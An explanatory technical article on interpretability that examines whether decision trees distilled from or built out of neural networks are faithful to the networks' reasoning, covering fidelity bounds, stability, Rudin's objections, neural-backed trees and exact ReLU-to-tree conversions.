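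With these methods, the tree explains a different network from the one ordinary training would produce. If a hospital already uses a network, retraining it with a penalty and extracting a tree shows how the new network behaves but little about the old one. High fidelity may also mean that the penalty has made the network too simple. On census data, Schaaf and colleagues strengthened the penalty until the average path fell from 39 tests to 1.7, and fidelity rose from 95% to 100%. In the extreme case, a tree with one leaf perfectly matches a network that gives every input the same answer. Fidelity after regularisation should therefore be read together with the regularised network's accuracy.

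Simplifying a network can also make it more accurate. In an artificial example with 250 noisy training points, a network trained without a penalty reached 82.96% accuracy, while one trained with Wu and colleagues' regional penalty reached 93.08%, and the average path through its surrogate tree was less than half as long. The penalty improved accuracy by preventing overfitting. Where that happens, a hospital willing to replace its network could get both a better network and a better surrogate.

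### What a guarantee covers

Fidelity on a sample is only an estimate of fidelity on the whole distribution. Ozaki and colleagues use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to calculate how many labels a program must request from a model before it can trust the tree. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a finite set of possible trees, and let $k$ be the number of disagreements they accept in the training sample. If the sample size $m$ is at least $k/\varepsilon$ and satisfies

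$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k$$

then, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, every tree in $\mathcal{H}$ with at most $k$ disagreements has a fidelity of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The "probably" in the name refers to $\delta$, the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$, the share of disagreements that they tolerate.

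They tested this on four language models from the BERT family, which can fill in a missing word. Each sentence had a blank in place of the subject, followed by a birth period, a birthplace and an occupation, and they checked whether the model rated "he" or "she" as more likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$, ten tests per tree and up to ten accepted disagreements, the formula requires 409 examples. This guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the tree agrees with the language model on at least 80% of sentences.

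One step in the proof mistakenly replaces a number with a smaller one instead of a larger one. The guarantee still holds in this case, because a direct calculation with the binomial distribution, using the paper's count of possible trees, gives a chance of failure below one in 10,000. The theorem also assumes that one of the possible trees reproduces the model exactly, which may be false for a language model. But this assumption only ensures that a suitable tree exists, so the guarantee applies without it if the program finds a tree with few enough disagreements.

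The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the examples came, which in this experiment consists of 360 sentences built from 5 periods, 9 places and 8 occupations. The required sample of 409 exceeds this number because the theory allows repetitions. Querying each sentence once and calculating the fidelity exactly would have been simpler. Ozaki and colleagues did this as a check and found average fidelities between 94.4% and 99.1%, far above the guaranteed 80%. These figures do not cover sentences with other occupations or a different structure.

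TREPAN chooses queries to suit particular leaves. Ozaki and colleagues point out that this changes the distribution of examples, so the bound would need a new analysis. The bound also doesn't apply directly to soft trees, because their weights can take any value, which makes the set of possible trees infinite.

A fresh test sample gives a simpler guarantee for any finished tree. If the tree and the network agree on all of 300 new inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs from the same distribution. With 10,000 new images and a measured fidelity of 97%, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point. Frosst and Hinton could have measured fidelity by comparing the tree's predictions with the network's on the MNIST test set.

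## Whether the tree decides for the same reasons as the network

A tree can give the same output as a network on 97% of inputs and still reach that output in a different way. Bastani and colleagues state that an extracted tree "mirrors the computation" of the original model as long as it approximates the model well. Written out in steps, the inference is:

1. The tree gives the same output as the network on nearly all test inputs.
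2. A path through the tree shows why the tree gives its output.
3. The path therefore shows why the network gives its output.

The third statement follows only if we also assume that two models which agree on the test inputs do so for the same reasons. Higher fidelity cannot justify this assumption, because fidelity measures only how well the outputs match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms.

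Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, measure the two properties separately. "Decision fidelity" is high if a person could work out the decision from the input and the explanation. "Explanation fidelity" compares the relevance that the explanation gives to each feature, $\mathbf{h}$, with the relevance in a trusted reference explanation, $\mathbf{h}^*$:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}^* - \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}^* \rVert}$$

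In one hiring example, gender may influence a decision even though the applicant's qualifications alone would be enough to derive it. Suppose the reference gives qualifications a relevance of 0.8 and gender 0.6. An explanation that gives qualifications 0.8 but leaves out gender has an explanation fidelity of only 0.4, even if anyone could derive the decision from it. It is difficult to find a trustworthy reference for a real network.

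### Two features that always agree

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example of an explanation that has perfect fidelity but uses the wrong feature. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are perfectly correlated in the data. The network outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, and the tree outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$. They agree on every input from this distribution. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, the tree matches the network on only half of inputs.

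The correlation doesn't have to be perfect for the tree to look convincing. If both features are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of $\rho$, the tree's fidelity is

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Agreement is about 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 95.5% for 0.99. A tree and a network can therefore agree on 95% of inputs without using any of the same features.

If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, training a soft tree on those examples cannot reveal which one the network uses. The gradient for a filter's weight on $x_1$ equals the gradient for its weight on $x_2$, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A filter that starts with small weights therefore ends with roughly equal weights on both features, whichever one the network uses.

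Something similar can happen in the video game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so a program can learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. A tree extracted from such a program could test the ball's position and still make the same moves as the program. Readers of the tree would expect the program to keep playing well against an opponent that moved differently, but it would probably play worse.

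*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* also describes the grid world with lava, where the tree that revealed the flaw controlled the agent directly. A surrogate tree would have been less informative, because a network that headed for the goal and one that followed the wall could have made identical moves during training and so produced the same training data for the surrogate.

### The same tests in a different order

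If a tree agreed with the network on every possible input, it couldn't depend on the wrong feature, but it might still combine the right features differently from the network. Suppose a network approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income ($x_1 = 1$) and a clean credit record ($x_2 = 1$). Tree A tests income first, and tree B tests the credit record first.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Path in tree A | Path in tree B |
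|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ |

Both trees always give the same output as the network, but they refuse an applicant with neither qualification for different reasons. Tree A refuses because of low income, which it tests first, and tree B because of the credit record. The network may not test either one first, since a single unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can produce all four outputs by adding the two values.

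*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls a surrogate "faithful" if it matches the teacher's output on every input in the domain. Trees A and B both meet this definition, so it guarantees perfect fidelity but not that a tree decides for the same reasons as the network.

Perfect fidelity guarantees that the network gives a leaf's output to every input that satisfies the tests on the path to that leaf, so satisfying those tests is sufficient for that output. Tree A correctly implies that the network refuses everyone whose income is too low. But it doesn't show what the applicant with neither qualification should change, since the network would still refuse them if they raised only their income.

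### Repeated extraction

If the choice between equally good trees is arbitrary, repeating the extraction may produce a different one. Ding and colleagues tested this with soft trees that imitated hand-written controllers. They compared the normalised filters of one tree, $\mathbf{l}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{l}_M$, with those of another, $\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_N$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_m \lVert \mathbf{l}_m - \mathbf{x}_n \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_n \lVert \mathbf{l}_m - \mathbf{x}_n \rVert_1$$

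The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two filters' weights. The first sum adds up the difference between each filter in the second tree and the most similar filter in the first tree, wherever it is. The second sum does the same in the other direction, though the printed formula has two of its indices swapped. A distance of zero means every filter has an exact match in the other tree.

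The table shows the average distance from an imitating tree to a second tree trained the same way, to the controller written as a tree, and to trees with random weights. Cart pole had no controller written as a tree.

| Tree | Task | To a second imitator | To the controller | To random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, depth 3 | Cart pole | 0.21 | not available | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Soft, depth 4 | Lunar lander | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
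| Cascading, depths 3 and 3 | Lunar lander | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |

On lunar lander, the soft trees were much closer to each other than to random trees, so training produced some of the same filters each time. But they were only slightly closer to the controller they imitated than to random trees, and the cascading trees were no closer. Repeated extractions can therefore produce trees that share filters the controller lacks, so a stable tree may still be unfaithful.

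These distances are hard to interpret, partly because different weights can compute similar functions. Reversing the signs of a node's weights and bias and swapping its two subtrees leaves every prediction unchanged, but the formula counts the reversed filter as very different. The formula also misses the difference between loan trees A and B, which give different paths but have a distance of zero because they contain the same two tests. The hand-written controller is another limitation, because a network might be easier or harder for a tree to resemble, and its weights don't form a tree to compare with.

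Ding and colleagues also compared how three soft trees of depth 5 used the eight measurements in lunar lander. The trees had accuracies of 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8%, but over the same recorded run they gave the measurements considerably different importance. (In their main results, Ding and colleagues report an accuracy of only 87.6% for trees of this depth, and they don't explain the discrepancy.) The differences appeared with all three methods of calculating importance. One method uses the gradient of the tree's output, which doesn't change when a node is reversed, so reversed nodes cannot explain all the differences. Ding and colleagues conclude that imitating the original controller with trees is unsuitable for interpreting it. Their evidence supports this for the trees they trained, but they didn't test it on a network.

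Bastani and colleagues use a stricter measure of stability, the share of corresponding nodes in two trees that test the same feature at the same threshold. They extracted ten ordinary trees from a random forest that predicted diabetes. With 2,000 samples per node, the average share was 0.52 for their own method and 0.22 for the older born-again method. With 20,000 samples, it was 0.67 and 0.25, so a third of the nodes differed even with the better method. Because position counts, trees A and B would score zero, while Ding and colleagues' distance would rate them as identical, so anyone reporting stability needs to say what they compared.

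More samples help when one split is slightly better than another. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, calculate how many artificial inputs a program needs before it would choose the same split again with high probability. Their test implies roughly

$$n > \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the Gini scores of the two splits, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in estimating that difference, and $z$ depends on the confidence required. Halving the difference makes the required number four times as large. If two features always agree, their splits are tied and no number of samples can separate them.

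In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues extracted a five-level tree from the same random forest 100 times. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million samples per node. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average, and more samples didn't significantly improve this fidelity, so a programmer who looked only at fidelity wouldn't have noticed that the structure varied between runs with fewer samples. Zhou and colleagues accept some chance variation in a tree that replaces the original model, but a tree that explains it has to be reproducible.

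*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports a similar experiment on breast cancer data. Without stabilisation, the most common tree structure appeared in 11 of 100 extractions and tested the "worst radius" first. Another structure appeared in 5 and tested the "worst perimeter" first. With stabilisation, the tree that tests the radius first appeared 94 times. A cell nucleus with a large radius also has a large perimeter, so the two features are strongly correlated. The stabilised tree is reproducible, but this doesn't show that the original model relies on the radius more than on the perimeter.

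### Rudin's objection and the replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She writes that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. She also argues that an explanation model cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then make the original model unnecessary.

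A reader can detect some of these errors. While the network is in use, anyone with access to both models can run them on the same case and discard the path if the outputs differ. A programmer can also report fidelity for each leaf. A tree with an overall fidelity of 90% may match the network on 98% of inputs at the leaves that receive 90% of the data, but on only 18% at the other leaves. A reader could then rely on most paths and ignore the rest. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) goes further and proposes modelling only a region where a simple surrogate can be accurate.

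Perfect fidelity is also sometimes possible. A forest of ordinary trees can be rewritten as one tree that gives the same output for every input, though that tree may be far too large to read. Rudin is right that people could then use the tree instead of the forest.

Rudin's objection about features is harder to answer. A surrogate can make almost the same predictions as a model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through them. Comparing the two models' outputs for one defendant wouldn't settle this, because they could agree for different reasons.

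People who use surrogates can reply that a description of behaviour is useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) extracts a tree with 100 leaves from a neural controller for an electricity grid. The tree chooses the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Its upper levels summarise the controller's main behaviour as a few checks of how substations are connected, which lead to two switching actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a distilled tree to represent an agent's behaviour. An engineer can learn from such a tree what a controller usually does.

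Frosst and Hinton claim only that their tree describes the behaviour of its teacher network. Rudin doesn't reject such descriptions, but she proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because the word "explanation" suggests that they describe the original model's calculations. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what people may conclude from a surrogate. A good description of a network's behaviour is enough to predict what it will do on familiar inputs, but a defendant who contests a prediction, or a hospital that wants to use a model on different patients, needs to know which features the model depends on.

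Even a good description of a model's behaviour can mislead on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared Transformer language models with simplified versions of them. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on tests that required generalisation. Sometimes the original generalised correctly where the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better. Someone who studied only the simplified version could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the original generalises.

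### Changing the inputs

The simplest test of faithfulness is to change one feature, keep the others fixed and see whether the tree and the network respond in the same way. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, changing $x_2$ to −1 changes the network's output but not the tree's. The test can therefore show that the tree uses the wrong feature even if the tree and the network always agree on the original data. However, the changed inputs may be unrealistic, such as a patient who could not exist, and the network's response to them may not indicate much about how it handles real cases.

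A related check compares how important each feature is to each model, which avoids the use of artificial inputs. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls this "internal fidelity". The result depends on the method used to calculate importance, which may be unreliable.

Lakkaraju and colleagues built the first of these tests into the training of surrogates. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate that disagrees least with the original model under the worst small change to the inputs. For models that output a number, they prove that if this worst-case disagreement averages at most $\varepsilon$, the two models' responses to a small change in any single feature differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, because the responses can differ by no more than the gap between the models' outputs before the change plus the gap after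 it. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee because it limits only the gap before the change.

They also built surrogates for a five-layer network with data from one place and measured fidelity again in another. The three data sets described defendants on bail in two states, students in two school districts, and patients in two counties. The surrogates in the table are decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Any decision tree can be written in this form.

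| Method | Bail | School | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, an older method | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one decision set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, one set for each group of similar people | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE's fidelity fell by more than a fifth each time. A single decision set from ROPE matched the network less well than MUSE on the original data but better on the other data. A reader who chose a surrogate by its fidelity on the original data would therefore have picked MUSE, which was less reliable elsewhere. The sets for separate groups had the highest fidelity on both, but they leave a reader with several surrogates to study.

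### Models whose rule is known

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they know the rules inside the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained decision sets on the bail data, treated them as opaque and extracted surrogates using data from the other state. On average, MUSE's surrogates shared 4.39 rules and 11.81 features with the original, while ROPE's decision sets for separate groups shared 6.25 and 16.18. ROPE recovered more of the original rules, but the original models were decision sets rather than networks.

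In 2026, *Pando* tested whether various methods could identify the input fields that a model's output depends on. One baseline generated 200,000 small decision trees, removed those that contradicted ten answers from the model and took a vote among the rest. Its average $F_1$ score for naming the right fields was 68.0%, but only about 45% to 48% for rules four levels deep, even though it had the advantage of correctly assuming that the rule was a tree. Ten answers are very few, so a tree distilled from thousands of examples might do better.

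*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) had a large language model build surrogates for clinical models with planted flaws, using only queries to each model. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the clinical models' by 0.126 on average, but by 0.269 for neural networks, the largest difference for any kind of model. A difference of 0.269 changes the odds of an outcome by about 31%. The authors had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

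### Changing the network

Trees A and B give the same output for every applicant, so no test on inputs can distinguish them. A researcher has to intervene inside the network. Suppose the network computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ stands for income and $b$ for the credit record. In tree A, the record doesn't matter once an applicant fails the income test. But if the researcher sets $a$ to 0 and forces $b$ to 2, the network's output changes to 1. The same experiment with $a$ and $b$ exchanged is evidence against tree B, so neither tree describes the order in which this network works.

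*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses four criteria for a faithful surrogate. Three concern probabilities, accuracy and agreement on the predicted class. The fourth is an internal test, in which the researchers alter the network to preserve only the components named in the surrogate rule, and the rule must still match the altered network. This excludes rules that match the network only because of components not named in them. A distilled soft tree doesn't specify any components of its teacher, so to apply this test, somebody would first have to propose which part of the network corresponds to each node.

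Internal tests also have problems. In the loan example, $b$ is never 2 in normal use, so the network's response to that value may be irrelevant. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studied faithfulness scores for circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task. These scores sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one, and the ranking could depend on the values used to replace the rest of the network. In one set of wrongly ranked pairs, choosing by the score reduced performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points when the replacement value was zero.

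### The evidence on soft trees

Researchers appear to have rarely, if ever, used interventions to test whether a soft tree distilled from a network is faithful to it. The usual evaluation compares the tree's outputs with the network's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 34 publications for that approach, including work by Craven and Shavlik and by Bastani and colleagues. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which evaluates trees as explanations of a model's behaviour around one input, also measures stability and smoothness, but neither measure shows whether the tree gives the model's reasons.

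Ding and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared soft trees with the lunar-lander controller, because they knew the controller's rule. The trees hardly resembled that rule, but the distance measure the researchers used is too flawed to show how much this matters.

A more decisive experiment would take little work. A programmer could add two small marks to every image of a 3, one in each upper corner, train a network that receives no input from the upper right corner, and then distil it into a soft tree that receives the whole image. The gradient argument implies that each filter will give the two marks about equal weight because they always appear together, even though the network can only use the left one. Removing the right mark from new images would then change the tree's scores but not the network's output.

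## Trees that share the network's own computation

A distilled tree learns only from a network's outputs, so it can match them while relying on different features. A tree built from the network's own weights or hidden units has less freedom to do this. Researchers have replaced a network's last layer with a tree, rewritten whole networks as trees, and searched hidden units for a tree that the network may have learned. An adaptive neural tree is both a network and a tree from the start, but this doesn't help explain an existing ordinary network.

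### Replacing the last layer

Wan and others introduced neural-backed decision trees (NBDTs) in 2021 (ICLR). An image classifier usually ends with a linear layer that gives class $k$ the score $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h}$ plus a bias, where $\mathbf{h}$ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the weights for that class. Classes with similar weights tend to get similar scores, so the method repeatedly merges the most similar classes or groups of classes until they form a binary tree with one leaf per class. Each inner node gets the average of the weight vectors of the leaves below it.

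To route an image, the program computes the inner product of $\mathbf{h}$ with each child's vector and turns the two results into branch probabilities with a softmax. Because each vector is an average, every decision compares two groups of classes by their average score, leaving out the biases. The tree can therefore predict a different class from the network. Suppose the network gives "cat" a score of 9, "frog" 1, "car" 6.5 and "truck" 5.5. The network predicts "cat", but the animals average 5 and the vehicles 6, so a greedy walk goes to the vehicles and ends at "car". Multiplying the probabilities along each path also favors "car", which gets 0.53 to 0.27 for "cat".

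Wan and others reduce such conflicts by fine-tuning the network (training it further from its existing weights) with a second loss added, which is lower when the tree gives the correct class a higher path probability. The table shows test accuracy for WideResNet, a large image classifier, and for the NBDT made from it. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set | Original network | NBDT |
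|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |

The NBDT is almost as accurate as the original network, and on CIFAR-10 it is far more accurate than the best adaptive neural tree, which reached 93.28%. Given their error rates, the NBDT and the original network could still disagree on between 0.07% and 4.83% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

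A path through an NBDT accurately describes how the model in use gets from its last hidden layer to a class, but not how it computed that layer. Only 6,400 of this WideResNet's about 36.5 million parameters are weights in the last layer for ten classes. Aytekin (2022) similarly objects in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that replacing the last layer with a tree lets people judge whether a decision looks right but doesn't give them its complete reasoning. The fine-tuning also changes the hidden layers, so the path explains the fine-tuned network rather than the one that Wan and others started with.

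People name the inner nodes afterwards, as they do with an adaptive neural tree's routers. Wan and others tested possible names with photographs of classes absent from training. For example, if a node of a CIFAR-10 tree separates animals from vehicles, an elephant should take the animal branch.

### What the user studies measured

In one survey by Wan and others, participants saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to find the error from the model's explanations without seeing the final prediction. One version of the survey used class probabilities and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The other used the NBDT's intermediate decisions and their probabilities. Participants found the error in 87 of 600 responses with saliency maps and in 237 of 600 with the tree.

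The tree did almost three times as well as the saliency maps, but guessing among three images would give about 200 correct answers. The tree was therefore only slightly better than guessing, and the saliency maps were much worse. This is partly because about 37% of the NBDT's errors happen at the last decision, which the survey hid.

In another survey, people classified heavily blurred photographs. They gave 163 correct answers out of 600 without help, and 255 when they could see the predictions of the original network and the NBDT. The two models always disagreed, and each was right on 30% of the images, but 312 answers followed the NBDT and only 167 followed the network. Wan and others see this as a sign of greater trust in the tree, but the tree was no more accurate than the network, so the extra trust was unwarranted. Participants saw the tree's intermediate decisions but only a class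 and a confidence for the network, so the extra detail may have made the tree more persuasive.

Wan and others asked people which explanation they would trust, and 65.9% of the 374 who chose one preferred the NBDT to a saliency map. The share rose to 73.5% for misclassified images, where both models had made the same wrong prediction and trusting either was a mistake. These surveys are good evidence that people like the explanations, but weaker evidence that people can use them to judge when the model is wrong.

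### Rewriting a whole network as a tree

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, z)$ from a weighted sum $z$. Such a unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, in which case it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear function of the input. A tree can therefore reproduce it by testing one unit at a time. Take a network with two hidden units:

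$$N(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The equivalent tree has two tests on each path and four leaves, each holding a linear function.

| $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$ |
| yes | no | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| no | yes | $-(x_1 - x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ |
| no | no | 0 |

For the input $(3, 1)$, both units are on and the output is 4 − 2 = 2. The leaf gives the same number and shows that the output depends only on $x_2$ in this region, so lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 2 does not change the output. If $x_1$ falls below 1, the second unit turns off and the output becomes $x_1 + x_2$.

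The same method works for deeper networks. Let $\mathbf{W}_0$ and $\mathbf{W}_1$ be the weights of the first two layers, and let $\mathbf{a}_0$ contain a 1 for every first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Aytekin shows that the second layer then applies the filters

$$(\mathbf{W}_1 \odot \mathbf{a}_0)^{\top}\, \mathbf{W}_0^{\top}$$

directly to the input. The operation $\odot$ sets all the outgoing weights of inactive units to zero. Every test in the tree is therefore an oblique split on the original features, as in a hardened soft tree, but its weights depend on the results of earlier tests.

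*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already described an exact conversion of ReLU networks into trees, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) states the equivalence as a theorem for fully connected networks with one output. The network and the tree give the same output for every input, so the tree's fidelity is perfect on any distribution. Aytekin extends the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks, and to units with smooth activation functions, but accepts that the smooth case may not be useful because a single unit needs infinitely many branches.

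A small exact tree can reveal real faults in a network. Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute $y = x^2$ from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree has 16 leaves, but many of its paths are contradictory. For example, no number can be below −1.16 and also above 0.32. Removing these paths leaves five:

| Range of $x$ | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
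| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

Aytekin points out that the network did not learn the symmetry of the function and becomes less accurate far outside the middle ranges. At $x = 10$, it gives about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that it gives about −0.23 at $x = 0.11$, although a square cannot be negative. These faults must be the network's, because the tree computes the same function. With a distilled tree, a reader would first have to check whether the tree had introduced them.

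### Why exact trees become unreadable

A network with $n$ hidden units can need $2^n$ leaves. Suppose it has $n$ inputs and computes

$$N(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

where none of the $c$'s is zero. Every combination of positive and negative inputs switches on a different set of units and so produces a different linear function. There are $2^n$ combinations, and a leaf can hold only one linear function, so no tree of this kind can have fewer than $2^n$ leaves. With 20 units, the tree has more than a million leaves, while the formula for the network has 20 terms. In this case, the network is much easier to read than its exact tree.

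In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use the same relationship in reverse, using a network to encode a tree. They show that $M$ units are enough to represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share parameters.

Pruning helps most when there are few inputs. With two inputs, 64 units in one layer can divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. With 784 pixels, all $2^{64}$ on/off combinations, or about 18 billion billion, may be possible. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) splits on a unit only where that unit could still be either on or off, which avoids building impossible branches but cannot remove branches that some input can reach.

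Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches. For MNIST, this would leave at most 60,000 leaves, one for each training image. The tree would no longer match the network exactly, because it would have no answer for a new image that belonged to a removed leaf. Aytekin proposes treating such images as invalid where the application allows it.

Understanding a single prediction requires only one path through the tree, but that path can be very long. For a network with 64 hidden units and 784 inputs, it can contain 64 filters with 50,176 weights. This is eight times as many as a path through Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree, which was already hard to read. The conversion also gives no indication of what each filter detects.

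As in the loan example from the previous section, the order of the tests isn't part of the network's computation, so a reader can rely on the complete list of unit states along a path but not on their order.

An exact tree may also be more complicated than its task requires. Suppose the small network is a classifier that predicts class 1 if $N(\mathbf{x})$ is positive. Even after pruning, the exact tree needs a third test to determine the sign of $2x_2$ in the first row. A simpler tree predicts class 1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_2 > 0$, and class 0 otherwise. It always predicts the same class as the network, but no hidden unit computes its second test. The simpler tree is therefore better than the exact tree for predicting the classifier's output but worse for studying how the classifier computes it.

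### Recovering a tree from hidden units

A network may have learned a much smaller tree than the one an exact conversion produces. Older methods looked for this smaller tree by training a tree on the hidden units. Li and colleagues write that some rounded each unit's output to a few values and used a standard algorithm to learn how these values determine the network's output. They warn that axis-aligned trees extracted in this way can have far too many rules, because a network's boundaries usually don't run parallel to the axes. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also starts from the network's internal computation, and treats the processing of each input as one path through an equivalent tree.

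Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves when a program can recover a hidden tree efficiently. The inputs are $d$ features, each 0 or 1, and the network must give the same outputs as some ordinary tree with one feature per test. The proof also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a weighted sum of a network's hidden units can express important features of the input. For each path $S$ from the root to any node, let $\mathrm{AND}_S(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the input passes all the tests on that path and 0 otherwise. There must be a weight vector $\mathbf{v}_S$ with

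$$\mathbf{v}_S \cdot \varphi(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{AND}_S(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x}, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{v}_S \rVert \le \tau$$

where $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$ contains the outputs of all the hidden units and $\tau$ limits the size of the weights.

The algorithm begins with an empty path and extends it by one test at a time. For each candidate, it trains a linear probe, a simple linear model that tries to calculate $\mathrm{AND}_S$ from the hidden units. If the probe fails, the algorithm drops the path and all its extensions. It then combines the surviving paths into the tree that agrees most often with the network. The search stays manageable because hidden units cannot represent too many different paths with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that at most

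$$2^{3k+4}\, \tau^2 B^2$$

paths with $k$ tests can pass, where $B$ is the greatest length of $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$. This limit doesn't depend on the number of input features.

The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a tree that disagrees with the network on at most a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For a tree of depth $r$, the running time is polynomial in $d$, $2^r$ and the other quantities, including $\tau$, $B$ and $1/\varepsilon$. If all inputs are equally likely, the factor $2^r$ disappears. Learning the tree from random examples instead probably takes time that grows like $d^r$. With 100 features and a depth of 5, $d^r$ is 10 billion and $2^r$ is 32. Looking inside the network matters because the problem is NP-hard in general for a program that can only query the network's outputs.

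The theorem guarantees high fidelity but not faithfulness. Suppose the hidden units in the loan example include income, the credit record, the unit that combines them and a constant. Linear probes can then recover every path of both the tree that tests income first and the tree that tests the credit record first, so the theorem doesn't determine which tree the algorithm should return. A successful probe also shows only that a feature is present in the hidden units, and the network may not use it.

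Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 input features. At each step, the program kept only the $k$ paths with the lowest probe error. The table shows how often the recovered tree agreed with the true one for five random trees of depth 5.

| Paths kept | Agreement | Share of possible paths tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 81% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 87% to 97% | 0.0029% |
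| 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 0.0218% |

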